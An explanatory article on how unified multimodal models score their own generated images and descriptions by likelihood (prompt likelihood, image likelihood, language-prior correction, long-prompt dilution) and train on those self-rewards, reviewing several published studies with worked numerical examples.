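# Self-rewarding multimodal models: scoring their own images and descriptions by likelihood

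## How a model can grade its own images and descriptions

A unified multimodal model is a single neural network that can both describe images and generate them from text, so it can grade its own output. After generating an image from a prompt, it takes the image as input and computes how probable the prompt is given the image. After describing an image, it computes how probable the original image is given the description. Researchers call this grade a self-reward and use it to train the model further without human labels or a separate scoring model.

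Suppose the model generates four images from the prompt "two cats asleep". It then takes each image as input and assigns a probability to every word of the prompt in turn.

| Image | "two" | "cats" | "asleep" | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats, both asleep | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| Two cats, one awake | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.74 |
| One cat, asleep | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.03 |
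| Five cats, all asleep | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.26 |

The last column is the score, which is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The first image has the best score and the fourth has the worst, so those two become a training example (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), and the middle two are not used.

Real runs look much the same. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew eight candidates per input from Janus-Pro-7B, a unified model with about seven billion parameters, and in their main setting kept the best and the worst. The sharp drop at "two" is also realistic. In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored a prompt asking for two cats against images with two cats and images with five. The images with five cats mainly lowered the likelihood of the word "Two".

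The whole loop has four steps:

1. Sample several candidates for one input.
2. Swap the roles, so that each candidate becomes an input and the original input becomes the target.
3. Compute how probable the target is given each candidate. This is the candidate's score.
4. Train the model towards the candidates that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

For descriptions, the loop starts from an image and the candidates are texts. Hong and colleagues ran the loop in both directions, using 5,600 prompts and 5,600 images. The prompts were not paired with the images, so no training image had a caption.

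### Tokens, likelihood and teacher forcing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood. If each word in the table counts as one token, "two cats asleep" has a log-likelihood of −1.31 given the first image and −3.79 given the fourth. The last column divides these by the three tokens to get averages, so that a long prompt doesn't score worse than a short one merely because it is long.

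A model normally generates text by sampling a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it and repeating. In a teacher-forced pass, the text is already fixed, so the model processes it once and we read off the probability it gave to each next token in the text. The name comes from training, where the model also gets the correct text up to each point instead of its own predictions. Because nothing is sampled, the same image and prompt give the same score each time, and a single pass is enough.

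Text already comes in tokens, but images have to be converted. *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compressed a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding one of 8,192 learned codes. A language model could then predict the resulting 1,024 tokens one after another, as it predicts words. Of the two unified models that come up most often in this literature, Janus-Pro also makes images as discrete tokens, while BAGEL uses diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it over a number of steps.

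Researchers classify BAGEL in different ways. Huang and colleagues call it an autoregressive-diffusion model ("autoregressive" means one token after another), while Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, classify it as a diffusion model. *GIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for images that take reasoning to draw, describes it as a language model connected to a separate generation head through a lightweight interface. The important point for self-rewarding is that BAGEL has token probabilities for its text but not for its images. Scoring an image by its prompt works whether or not the image is made of tokens, because only the prompt needs a likelihood. Scoring a description by its image is straightforward only when the image is a string of tokens.

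The understanding branch turns images into text, and the generation branch turns text into images. The branches may be separate parts of the network or two ways of running the same network.

There are two common ways to train on the scores. Preference training takes a better and a worse output for the same input, called a preference pair, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Group-relative reinforcement learning uses the whole group of candidates. It gives each candidate an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

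### Why use the model's own score

Such scores usually come from people. Annotators compare outputs, and a developer fits a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the generator against it. Huang and colleagues object that annotation is expensive, that the data is hard to collect, and that each new iteration incurs the cost again. Hong and colleagues cite one multimodal alignment project that used 200,000 human preference annotations. For language models, the count can pass a million, according to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

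Yuan and colleagues also raise two problems that would remain even if labels were free. The skill of the human annotators may cap what a reward model can learn. Developers also typically freeze the reward model before the main training begins, so it cannot improve along with the model it scores.

The other motive is specific to unified models, which often recognise errors that they still make when generating. Pan and colleagues start from the premise that a unified model can read fine visual detail correctly and still fail to draw a coherent picture from a complex prompt. They attribute this gap partly to training pipelines that put understanding first and give generation less supervision, and partly to joint training, which can make gains in one task hurt the other. *GIR-Bench* adds that the reasoning seems to happen mainly in the language-model component, and that a narrow interface passes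 too little of it to the generation head. It also cites the training data as a cause, since they are largely static image-text pairs and seldom show a picture being made step by step.

*Understanding-in-Generation* (2025) exploits the gap without any training. It gives the model its own image and the prompt, with instructions to break the prompt into parts and look for each part in the image. The model lists missing objects, wrong colours and wrong spatial relations, and this list serves as an instruction for editing the image. This method corrects one image at a time, whereas a self-reward uses the same ability during training to try to make later images better from the start.

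### History

The idea is older than unified models. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) applied it to two translators, one from English to French and one from French to English. The first translated an English sentence into French, and the reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the original English sentence, given that French. This reward didn't require a correct French translation, so ordinary monolingual text could serve as training material.

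They also added a second reward, from a language model that scored how natural the intermediate sentence was. Its weight was 0.005, against 0.995 for the reconstruction reward. A check like this makes sense, because otherwise a garbled sentence could score well if it contained enough information to reconstruct the original.

Xia and colleagues measured their results in BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human reference translations. Their French-to-English system, which started from a tenth of a corpus of 12 million sentence pairs, scored 27.50. An ordinary system scored 22.27 when trained on the same tenth and 27.49 when trained on the whole corpus. Monolingual text therefore replaced most of the paired data, but not all of it, because the two translators had to be passable before they could improve each other, and the early stages of training still mixed in paired sentences. The method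 was still in use in 2018, when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* described a system that also maximised the expected log-likelihood of reconstructing the source sentence.

Ding and colleagues brought the reversed likelihood to images in 2021 with CogView, their text-to-image model. They swapped the order of text and image in its training sequences and fine-tuned it until it could write captions. To choose an image for a caption, they generated 60 and picked the one that gave the caption the highest average log-likelihood. They called the negative of this number Caption Loss. DALL-E, the rival system described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), had generated 512 images and ranked them with a separate contrastive model, which scores how well an image matches a text.

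Ding and colleagues compared the two ways of ranking on CogView's own images. Self-ranking did better on Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how close the generated images are, as a group, to real ones. The contrastive model did better on Inception Score, an older measure that they consider unsuitable for this task. Neither measure compares an image with its own caption, so the results provide little evidence about which ranking follows prompts more faithfully. CogView used its score only to choose among finished images and did not learn from those choices.

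In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained a text-only model on its own grades of its own answers. The model, built on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each instruction and graded each one out of five three times, with the average as the reward. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were tied. The model trained on these pairs then produced the data for the next round. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the later rounds added no new examples of grading.

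Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the same three iterations, and Yuan and colleagues note that length and estimated quality tend to go together. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. The model also began with human data, including 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading that the researchers had filtered by human rankings.

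The methods also use different kinds of score. Yuan and colleagues asked their model for a grade, or verdict score, whereas the translators and CogView used a likelihood. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the self-reward as the log-probability of the model's own response given the prompt, which favours whatever the model was already most likely to produce. The multimodal score is instead the likelihood of the input given the output, so it draws on an ability that the model did not use when it made the output. This makes a unified model an interesting case, because one network does the work of both translators.

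### What the method assumes

A self-reward can help only if the understanding branch gets things right that the generation branch gets wrong. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap with 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." BAGEL did better in words on world knowledge (88.2%, against 58.5% in pictures) and on reasoning (35.7% against 5.4%), which fits the premise. But on instruction following, where the questions concern edits to an image, it scored 59% in words and 76% in pictures. OmniGen2, another unified model, showed a much larger difference in the same direction, from under 10% in words to over 55% in pictures. Most of the other unified models in the comparison still did better in words on this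 category, so the advantage for understanding is common but not universal.

The benchmark is also only indirect evidence about the assumption, because it tests answering questions rather than grading answers. To be useful as a scorer, the understanding branch only has to rank a handful of images for one prompt in roughly the right order, which is presumably easier than solving the task outright.

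A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues may be more informative. They taught three unified models false associations, such as an apple where the caption had said banana, by training either the understanding side or the generation side, and then tested both. The trained side learned the change, but the other side barely changed. At least in this test of about a hundred items, knowledge on one side apparently does not transfer to the other by itself. A reward is one way to transfer it.

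According to Hong and colleagues, the model must also have a basic alignment between images and text before their method can start. Self-scoring then depends on the model judging better than it generates, at least among the candidates for a single input, and not making the same errors in both roles. If the prompt asks for two cats and the understanding branch mistakes five cats for two, a picture of five cats gets a high score, and training will make the model produce more like it.

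## Scoring a generated image by the likelihood of its prompt

The score of a generated image is the average log-probability that the understanding branch gives to the prompt's tokens in one teacher-forced pass. With x₁ … x_L for the L tokens of the prompt and y for the image, the prompt likelihood is

S(y) = (1/L) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, y), summed over t = 1 … L.

Hong and colleagues use this mean as their reward for images. Huang and colleagues do too, but they start the sum at the second token of the sequence, presumably because the first is a start marker.

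Suppose the prompt is "two cats asleep outdoors" and each word is one token. One candidate image shows two cats and the other shows five. For simplicity, we assume the error affects the likelihood of only the first word.

| Image | "two" | "cats" | "asleep" | "outdoors" | Mean | Geometric mean of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 0.64 |
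| Five cats | −2.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.95 | 0.39 |

The wrong count lowers the log-probability of "two" by two nats (units of the natural logarithm), making the word about seven times less probable. Averaged over four tokens, this lowers the score by 0.5.

Dividing by L doesn't change the ranking of candidates, because they all share one prompt. Hong and colleagues count it as an advantage that the scored text is the same for every candidate, since a reward model that scores the outputs themselves may give higher scores to long ones.

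### What goes into the pass

The formula doesn't specify whether to put an instruction before the prompt. Huang and colleagues normally use none, reasoning that an instruction changes the absolute likelihoods but hardly affects the ranking within a group. For the InternVL3.5 family of scorers, they use "Describe the image" because it gave more stable rewards.

By contrast, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, always begin with the instruction "Describe this image in detail." They compute the same score with an outside model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which also wrote the training prompts by captioning about 100,000 images with the same instruction. They reason that different models and instructions produce different kinds of caption, so the scored text should be the kind that the scorer would write itself. The two positions are compatible if an instruction mostly shifts every candidate's score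 by the same amount, but neither group reports a direct comparison of training with and without an instruction.

Huang and colleagues also leave the token that marks the end of the text out of the average. Its likelihood is often much lower than that of ordinary words, and in a short prompt it makes up a large part of the average. When they trained BAGEL on its own scores, leaving the token out raised the trained model's result on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, from 88.5 to 89.5. On TIIF-Bench, which tests how well images follow short and long versions of instructions, the short-prompt result fell from 85.5 to 85.1 and the long-prompt result stayed at 84.3.

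An end token that was equally improbable for every candidate image would lower every score without changing the ranking. It can therefore affect the ranking only if its probability differs between images. The description may be less likely to end early when the picture is full of things that the prompt doesn't mention. If so, the end token carries some information about unrequested objects, and dropping it has a drawback as well as a benefit.

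The last choice is specific to BAGEL, which has one encoder for understanding images and another for generating them. Its understanding branch can take features from both. Models trained with both sets of features scored 89.5 on GenEval, compared with 87.8 for models trained with the understanding encoder alone. On TIIF, they scored higher on short prompts (85.1 against 83.6) but slightly lower on long ones (84.3 against 84.7).

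### Mean logarithm or geometric mean

Pan and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the reward, as in the last column of the table above. This is the exponential of the mean log-likelihood:

G(y) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_L)^(1/L) = exp(S(y)).

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used the same quantity to match images with captions. S and G rank candidates in the same order because the exponential function is increasing. A method that trains only on the best and worst candidates will therefore pick the same two with either score.

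The spacing is different, however, and this matters when every candidate gets an advantage. Add a third image to the example, with a score of −2.0:

| Candidate | S | Advantage from S | G | Advantage from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | −0.45 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Five cats | −0.95 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.0 |
| Third image | −2.00 | −1.3 | 0.14 | −1.2 |

The five-cat image scores above average with the logarithm, so training makes it somewhat more probable, but it scores almost exactly average with the geometric mean, so training barely changes its probability. The exponential shrinks score differences among bad images and enlarges them among good ones. When all the candidates have similar scores, the exponential is nearly linear over that range, so the two methods give almost the same advantages.

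Averaging the token probabilities arithmetically can rank images differently from the likelihood of the prompt. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a baseline that it writes as the arithmetic mean of the raw probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher arithmetic mean than two tokens at 0.4 each (0.5 against 0.4), but a lower geometric mean (0.3 against 0.4). An image that makes one word of the prompt very improbable can therefore still score well on the arithmetic mean, so this mean is poorly suited to catching single errors.

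### The language prior

Some prompts are easier to predict than others even without an image. A model will give "two cats asleep" a higher probability than "nineteen violet astrolabes" whatever image it is given, because the first is a more ordinary phrase. This language prior seems to be a problem for the method, because the score mixes how well an image fits the prompt with how predictable the prompt is without the image.

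A common correction is to subtract the text-only log-likelihood. The result estimates the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable the text becomes given the image. Chung and colleagues compute the text-only term by giving the model a black image in place of the real one. Lin and colleagues use random noise images and find that one to three are enough.

Huang and colleagues argue that this correction is unnecessary for group-relative training. All the candidates in a group share one prompt, so they have the same text-only likelihood, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If "two cats asleep outdoors" has a text-only mean of −2.0, the corrected scores in the example are 1.55 and 1.05 instead of −0.45 and −0.95, but the gap between them is still 0.5.

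With Pan and colleagues' geometric mean, the language prior instead multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove this factor, but they also divide by the group's standard deviation, which contains the same factor, so the prior again has no effect on the advantages.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of removing the language prior on the Winoground benchmark, where each case has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The text score counts the cases where a method picks the right caption for both images, and the image score counts those where it picks the right image for both captions. With LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, removing the prior raised the text score from 36.3% to 44.3% and left the image score at 37.0%. On EqBen, a similar benchmark, the text score rose from 25.7% to 42.9%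 and the image score stayed at 42.1%. The image scores had to stay the same because a caption's prior is the same for both images, so subtracting it can't change which image scores higher.

Chung and colleagues' correction raised the Winoground image score for a LLaVA model from 24.7% to 31.8%, but it changed the averaging as well as the prior. Their baseline is the arithmetic mean described above, while their corrected score averages logarithms. For a fixed caption, only the change in averaging can affect which image is chosen, so the result is not a counterexample.

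The prior does not cancel when the text changes. Chung and colleagues gave a model greyscale pictures of fruit and vegetables and compared captions such as "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". Their uncorrected score favoured the natural colour over the one in the picture in a third of the categories, and their corrected score did so in only one. The effect was much larger in a test cited by Lin and colleagues, where the wrong captions were scrambled sentences. A model given only noise images still found the right caption 99.1% of the time, against 20% by chance.

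This matters for image scoring whenever someone compares scores across prompts. If a developer keeps only images that score above −1.0, a perfect picture of nineteen violet astrolabes might be rejected at −2.5 because the phrase is so rare, while the picture of five cats is accepted at −0.95. Subtracting the mean score of a batch of mixed prompts would cause a similar problem, since images for easy prompts would tend to score above the mean.

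Comparing scores across models raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues trained two versions of X-Omni, a unified model, and the average reward began at 0.045 for the regular version and 0.018 for the weak one. They take this as evidence that the reward reflects generation quality, which may well be right, since the weak version was far worse at generating images (0.21 against 0.68 on GenEval). But each version scored its own images, and the two may assign different probabilities to the same prompts even without an image. A fairer test would use one scorer for both sets of images.

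Even within a group, cancelling the constant doesn't make the score more sensitive to the image. In a teacher-forced pass, the model gets all the earlier words of the prompt, and these may be enough to predict the next one. If a prompt mentions "two cats" and later "the two cats", the model can copy the second "two" from the first, whatever the image shows. Such tokens have high probabilities for every candidate image, so they contribute almost nothing to the ranking.

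### What the score would mean in a consistent model

Bayes' rule connects the prompt likelihood to the generator's own probabilities. Suppose that a model had one joint probability distribution over prompts and images, and that both branches followed it exactly. Then

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) + log p(x).

The left side is the log-likelihood of the prompt given the image, which is L times the score. The last term on the right is the language prior, which is the same for every candidate. Ranking images by prompt likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by

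log p(y | x) − log p(y).

The first term is the generator's log-likelihood for the image given this prompt. The second is the image's unconditional log-likelihood, meaning how probable the image is when the prompt could be anything. An image scores well if the prompt makes it much more probable than it would otherwise be.

For example, take a prompt of 20 tokens with a text-only log-likelihood of −40, and two images made of tokens:

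| Image | log p(y given x) | log p(y) | Difference | log p(x given y) | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland picture | −5,000 | −5,010 | 10 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Specific picture | −5,030 | −5,060 | 30 | −10 | −0.5 |

The generator is far more likely to produce the bland picture, even for this prompt. But it would also produce that picture for many other prompts, so the picture is weak evidence of what the prompt was, and the specific picture gets the better score. Even in a perfectly consistent model, the score would not simply favour whatever the generator was most likely to produce.

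The score leaves out the probability of the image itself. Lin and colleagues note that the most probable image for a given text depends on this probability multiplied by the prompt likelihood. They drop the image probability because they can't compute it, and argue that this is acceptable when all the images are about equally probable. That is reasonable for a collection of real photographs, but less so for generated images, some of which may have extra limbs or melted faces. A distorted picture can still score well if its prompt is easy to recover. The early work on pairs of translators dealt with the same weakness by adding a small reward for natural sentences, but the prompt likelihood has no such term. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't directly optimise aesthetics or safety, and suggest adding specialised reward models for these.

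Real models are not consistent in the way the derivation requires. Lin and colleagues found that removing the language prior could improve accuracy even on data the model had trained on. If the model had learned the true probability of text given an image, no correction should have helped there. They conclude that the model gives common texts too much probability.

Wang and colleagues found that false associations taught to one side of a model barely transfer to the other, which also suggests that the two sides are inconsistent. In a consistent model, changing the probability of a caption given an image would also change the probability of the image given the caption, unless the overall probabilities of captions or images shifted to compensate.

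The derivation is therefore a guide to what the score favours, but it can't replace measuring it. In a consistent model, self-scoring would also give the generator no new information, because the generation branch would already contain everything needed to compute the score.

### Long prompts

Because the score is a mean over the prompt's tokens, one error counts for less in a longer prompt. The two-nat error in the cat count lowers a four-token mean by 0.5 but an 80-token mean by 0.025. Liu and colleagues train on captions of 200 to 400 words, and at 400 tokens the same error would lower the mean by 0.005.

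Small differences cause trouble because the likelihoods of the other tokens also vary between candidates. The likelihood of "asleep" or "outdoors" will differ a little from image to image for reasons unrelated to errors, such as the lighting or the angle. If only the count varied, dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale the 0.025 back up, and the advantages would be the same as for the short prompt.

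Suppose each of the other tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. In a four-token prompt, the other three have a combined standard deviation of about 0.35 nats, and the two-nat error is nearly six times as large. In an 80-token prompt, the other 79 have a combined standard deviation of about 1.8 nats, so the error barely stands out. On these assumptions, making the prompt 20 times as long makes the error about five times harder to detect, although its effect on the average shrinks by a factor of 20.

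Huang and colleagues tried to reduce dilution by normalising each token's score before averaging. Write ℓᵢₜ for the log-likelihood of token t given image i, and mₜ for the mean of that value over all the images in the group. The advantage of image i is then

Aᵢ = (1/L) · Σ (ℓᵢₜ − mₜ) / (sₜ + ε), summed over t = 1 … L,

where sₜ is a standard deviation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. They tried three versions of sₜ, computed over all scored tokens, over the tokens of one prompt's group, or separately for each position in the prompt.

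| BAGEL trained on its own scores | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary average | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Token-level, all scored tokens | 88.4 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Token-level, one prompt's group | 88.5 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Token-level, each position | 88.8 | 84.1 | 82.1 |

None of the variants is better overall, and Huang and colleagues kept the ordinary average. The first two could hardly have solved the problem, because when every token shares the same standard deviation, the formula reduces to the ordinary score minus the group's mean, divided by a constant. They point out that this only rescales the advantages. It can change how strongly the model learns from one prompt relative to another, but it can't make the wrong word stand out more within a prompt. The differences of about a point between these rows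 may be partly chance, so the gain from 84.3 to 85.1 on long prompts is weak evidence of an improvement.

The version with a separate standard deviation for each position does change the weights, and it gave the worst result on long prompts. A likely reason is that normalisation gives every token the same influence, even if the log-likelihood of "two" varies by a nat between images and that of "the" by a thousandth of a nat. The ordinary average already gives most weight to the words whose likelihood varies most, which are often the important ones.

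Huang and colleagues leave much longer prompts to future work, but Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well the score works on them. They used the score to train two image generators, Z-Image and Qwen-Image-2512, on their long captions. For 2,000 new captions of the same kind, they then had Gemini 3 Flash compare images generated before and after training. The trained Z-Image won 61.5% of the comparisons and lost 34.7%, a net gain of 26.8 points. The net gain for Qwen-Image-2512 was 16.2 points.

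The training also helped with short prompts. On GenEval, Z-Image rose from 0.75 to 0.82 overall, from 0.75 to 0.85 on counting and from 0.59 to 0.73 on giving each object the right attributes. Such errors affect only a few words of a 300-word caption, yet the generator learned to make fewer of them. This suggests that dilution does not prevent learning at this length. The conditions were favourable, however, because the scorer had 32 billion parameters and had written the captions itself. Token likelihoods might be noisier if a smaller understanding branch scored prompts written by human users.

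Another way to limit dilution is to change which text is scored. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model that makes advertising posters. They replaced the caption with a structured list of the words that should appear on the poster, and the instruction with a request to transcribe them. Nearly every scored token then concerned the lettering, except the list's labels, which are the same for every candidate. On 5,000 test samples, the share of posters with all their text correct rose from 68% to 75%, according to a separate model that checked the text character by character.

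### Tests of whether the score tracks errors

A good score should fall when the image contradicts the prompt, and the drop should come from the words that don't match the image. Huang and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the image. Besides the test with cats, they used a prompt that mentions a guitar. When they replaced the guitar in the image with a chair, the likelihood of "guitar" fell sharply. In both tests, the average likelihood over the whole prompt was higher for the correct images.

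Because the text is identical in each comparison, the language prior can't explain the result. But the test is small, with four pairs of images for each kind of error, and the errors are obvious, such as five cats versus two, or a chair versus a guitar. The candidates in a real group come from one model and one prompt, so many of the differences between them will be subtler.

In a larger experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the generated images but deleted all the words for counts, colours or regions from the prompts, then computed the reward again. The reward fell each time, most when they deleted the region words, and fell further when they deleted more kinds of word. They conclude that the reward reflects fine-grained alignment between text and image.

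This test probably does not isolate alignment. "Birds on the left" is true of a picture that shows two birds on the left, so a pure measure of agreement should not fall when "two" is deleted. Deletion also changes the text that the model predicts. The remaining words may form a less natural sequence, and later words lose context that made them easier to predict.

Removing a word can lower or raise the mean through arithmetic alone, without reflecting anything about the image. In the two-cat example, removing "two" and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the mean from −0.45 to −0.47, because "two" was slightly easier to predict than the average word. Removing "cats", which was harder to predict than average, raises it to −0.40.

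One control would be to delete the same words and measure the likelihood with a black or noise image, as Chung and colleagues and Lin and colleagues do to estimate the prior. If the reward fell by a similar amount, the text would be the cause. Another control would be to replace "two" with "three", which keeps the length and grammar the same, although the prior would still differ slightly between the two words.

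Winoground's image score measures how well a model chooses the right image for a fixed text when the differences are subtle, which is what self-scoring requires. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.0%, above the 25% expected by chance but far below the human score of 88.5% that Chung and colleagues list. BLIP, an older model, scored 21.5%. It did much better when the images differed more, ranking the right image first for 55.6% of captions in large-scale retrieval from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Both models are old, and newer ones are probably better, but these results are a reason for caution because the likelihood score may reliably distinguish a guitar from a chair and still be unreliable at distinguishing who is chasing whom.

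A prompt can require details it doesn't mention. Huang and colleagues give the example of "hot coffee", which suggests steam. The words "hot coffee" may be almost as probable given a picture without steam as given one with it, so drawing steam would add little to the score. Huang and colleagues suggest using a scorer with more knowledge of the world, or having the model first write out what the prompt implies, so that "steam" becomes one of the words to score. Liu and colleagues add that scoring in a single pass doesn't use a model's ability to reason step by step, which could make the reward less precise for prompts that need complex judgement.

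## Scoring a description by the likelihood of the image

The generation branch scores a description. Hong and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Give the understanding branch an image and sample several descriptions of it.
2. Give one description to the generation branch, as if it were a prompt for a new image.
3. Instead of generating anything, run a teacher-forced pass over the tokens of the original image and read off the probability of each.
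4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities, then do the same for the other descriptions.

With v₁ … v_N for the N tokens of the original image and d for the description, the image likelihood is

I(d) = (1/N) · Σ log p(vᵢ | v₁ … vᵢ₋₁, d), summed over i = 1 … N.

Hong and colleagues base this score on what they call an intuitive assumption, that an accurate description should make the original image probable. Their direct evidence is one illustrated example, in which the better of two descriptions has the higher score. Their other evidence is the model's performance after training.

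The assumption is harder to justify here than when a model scores its images, because the generation branch now scores the output of the understanding branch, and the generation branch is usually the weaker of the two. This may still work, since ranking eight descriptions of a picture is easier than drawing the picture. But a generator that has never learned to draw an astrolabe is unlikely to assign a higher probability to a picture of one when the description mentions it.

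### Two versions of the same image

*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two separate image encoders. For understanding, SigLIP turns the image into features that capture its meaning. For generation, a tokenizer divides a 384 by 384 pixel image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and replaces each square with one of 16,384 codes, giving a 24 by 24 grid of 576 tokens. The understanding branch therefore writes its description from the SigLIP features, while the generation branch computes the likelihood of the tokens.

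The separation is deliberate because the two tasks need different information. According to *Harmonizing Visual Representations for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), understanding relies on coarse, high-level features and generation on fine ones, and developers train image tokenizers mainly to reconstruct pixels. Such a tokenizer may record the exact grain of a wooden table without encoding that the object is a table.

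The codes may still contain a small object that SigLIP's features miss, which helps self-scoring because the second branch doesn't automatically repeat the first one's mistake. However, a correct statement about the meaning of a scene may be hard to connect to any particular codes.

The two versions of an image can show different parts of the picture. In training Janus-Pro, Chen and colleagues shrank images for understanding until the long side fitted and filled the rest with grey. For generation, they shrank them until the short side fitted and cropped the long side, which removes a quarter of the width of a 640 by 480 photograph. If a self-rewarding run keeps both settings, the model can correctly describe a boat at the left edge and then score the description against an image with the boat cropped out.

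### Compared with the probability of the description

A simpler score would be the probability that the model gave to its own description when it wrote it. This takes no second branch, but it favours safe and generic descriptions. Suppose a model has a photograph of a wet spaniel next to a canoe and writes two descriptions:

| Description | Log-likelihood given the image | Log-likelihood without an image | Difference |
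|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog" | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| "A wet brown spaniel shaking itself beside a red canoe" | −12 | −30 | 18 |

The simple score is higher for "A dog" (−3) than for the long sentence (−12). But "A dog" is a common phrase whatever the image shows, and this image made it only slightly more probable. The long sentence would be very unlikely without the image.

If a model's two branches agreed perfectly, the last column would also show how much each description raises the log-likelihood of the image, by Bayes' rule, as with prompts. The reverse score would therefore rank the spaniel first, by 16 nats.

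Averaging the simple score over the words ranks the ten-word sentence (−1.2 per word) above "A dog" (−1.5), but it replaces the total's penalty on every additional word with a bias toward predictable padding. "This is a picture of a dog" might have a total of −4 over seven words, or −0.57 per word, and would beat both. With the reverse score, the padded phrase should do about as well as "A dog", because it contains the same information about the image.

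A model could also compute the last column without an image generator, by scoring its description once with the real image and once with a blank one. Chung and colleagues use a black image as the blank. Subtracting the second score from the first matters here because the candidates are different texts, so the language prior no longer cancels. But the branch that wrote the description would also be scoring it. If it mistakes a seal for a spaniel, "spaniel" will be probable given the image and improbable given the blank, so the mistake gets a good score. The image likelihood comes from another part of the model, which may not make the same mistake.

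### When the model can't generate images

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, worked with LLaVA-1.5, which describes images but cannot make them. They started from the probability of the model's own text and corrected it with an outside score. For a sentence s, the first part is

R_T(s) = the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, given the image, the instruction and the text so far.

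Zhou and colleagues expected this part to neglect the image, because such models often lean on their knowledge of text. The second part therefore comes from CLIP, a contrastive model that turns images and texts into vectors:

R_I(s) = max(100 · cos(image vector, sentence vector), 0).

The reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = λ · R_I(s) + (1 − λ) · R_T(s), where λ sets the balance.

The model writes its answers one sentence at a time. At each step it samples several sentences and continues from those with the highest and lowest rewards, to produce both good and bad answers. An answer's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards, and the best and worst answers form a preference pair. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of this process on about 13,000 images with prompts.

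They compared the result with the original model and with their adaptation of Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the model grades its own answers. CHAIR measures how often descriptions mention objects that aren't in the picture, and LLaVA-Bench consists of open-ended questions about images.

| Model | Descriptions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
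| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.8% | 14.9% | 63.4 |
| Trained on its own grades | 24.0% | 6.7% | 61.2 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 21.0% | 6.0% | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 48.3% | 14.1% | 70.7 |
| Trained on its own grades | 37.0% | 8.8% | 65.6 |
| Trained on the combined reward | 28.0% | 7.3% | 74.7 |

The combined reward did better on all three measures at both sizes. But we can't tell from the table how much CLIP contributed, because the methods differ in several ways. One uses verdicts, while the other uses probabilities, an outside model and a sentence-by-sentence search. CLIP is also not fully independent of LLaVA, since Zhou and colleagues chose a version whose image encoder matches LLaVA's.

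The printed formula has two odd properties. The first is that its terms have very different scales. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has an R_T of about one in a million, while R_I can be as high as 100. If the formula were used as printed, the model's own probability would almost never affect the choice, so an implementation presumably has to rescale one of the terms.

The sum over sentences is also odd. Neither term can be negative, so each added sentence raises an answer's reward or leaves it unchanged. With CLIP scores alone, five sentences at 25 points each beat three at 30 (125 against 90), although every sentence in the shorter answer fits the image better. The low rate of absent objects suggests that this didn't fill the answers with invented objects, but a developer who copied the formula would do well to track answer length.

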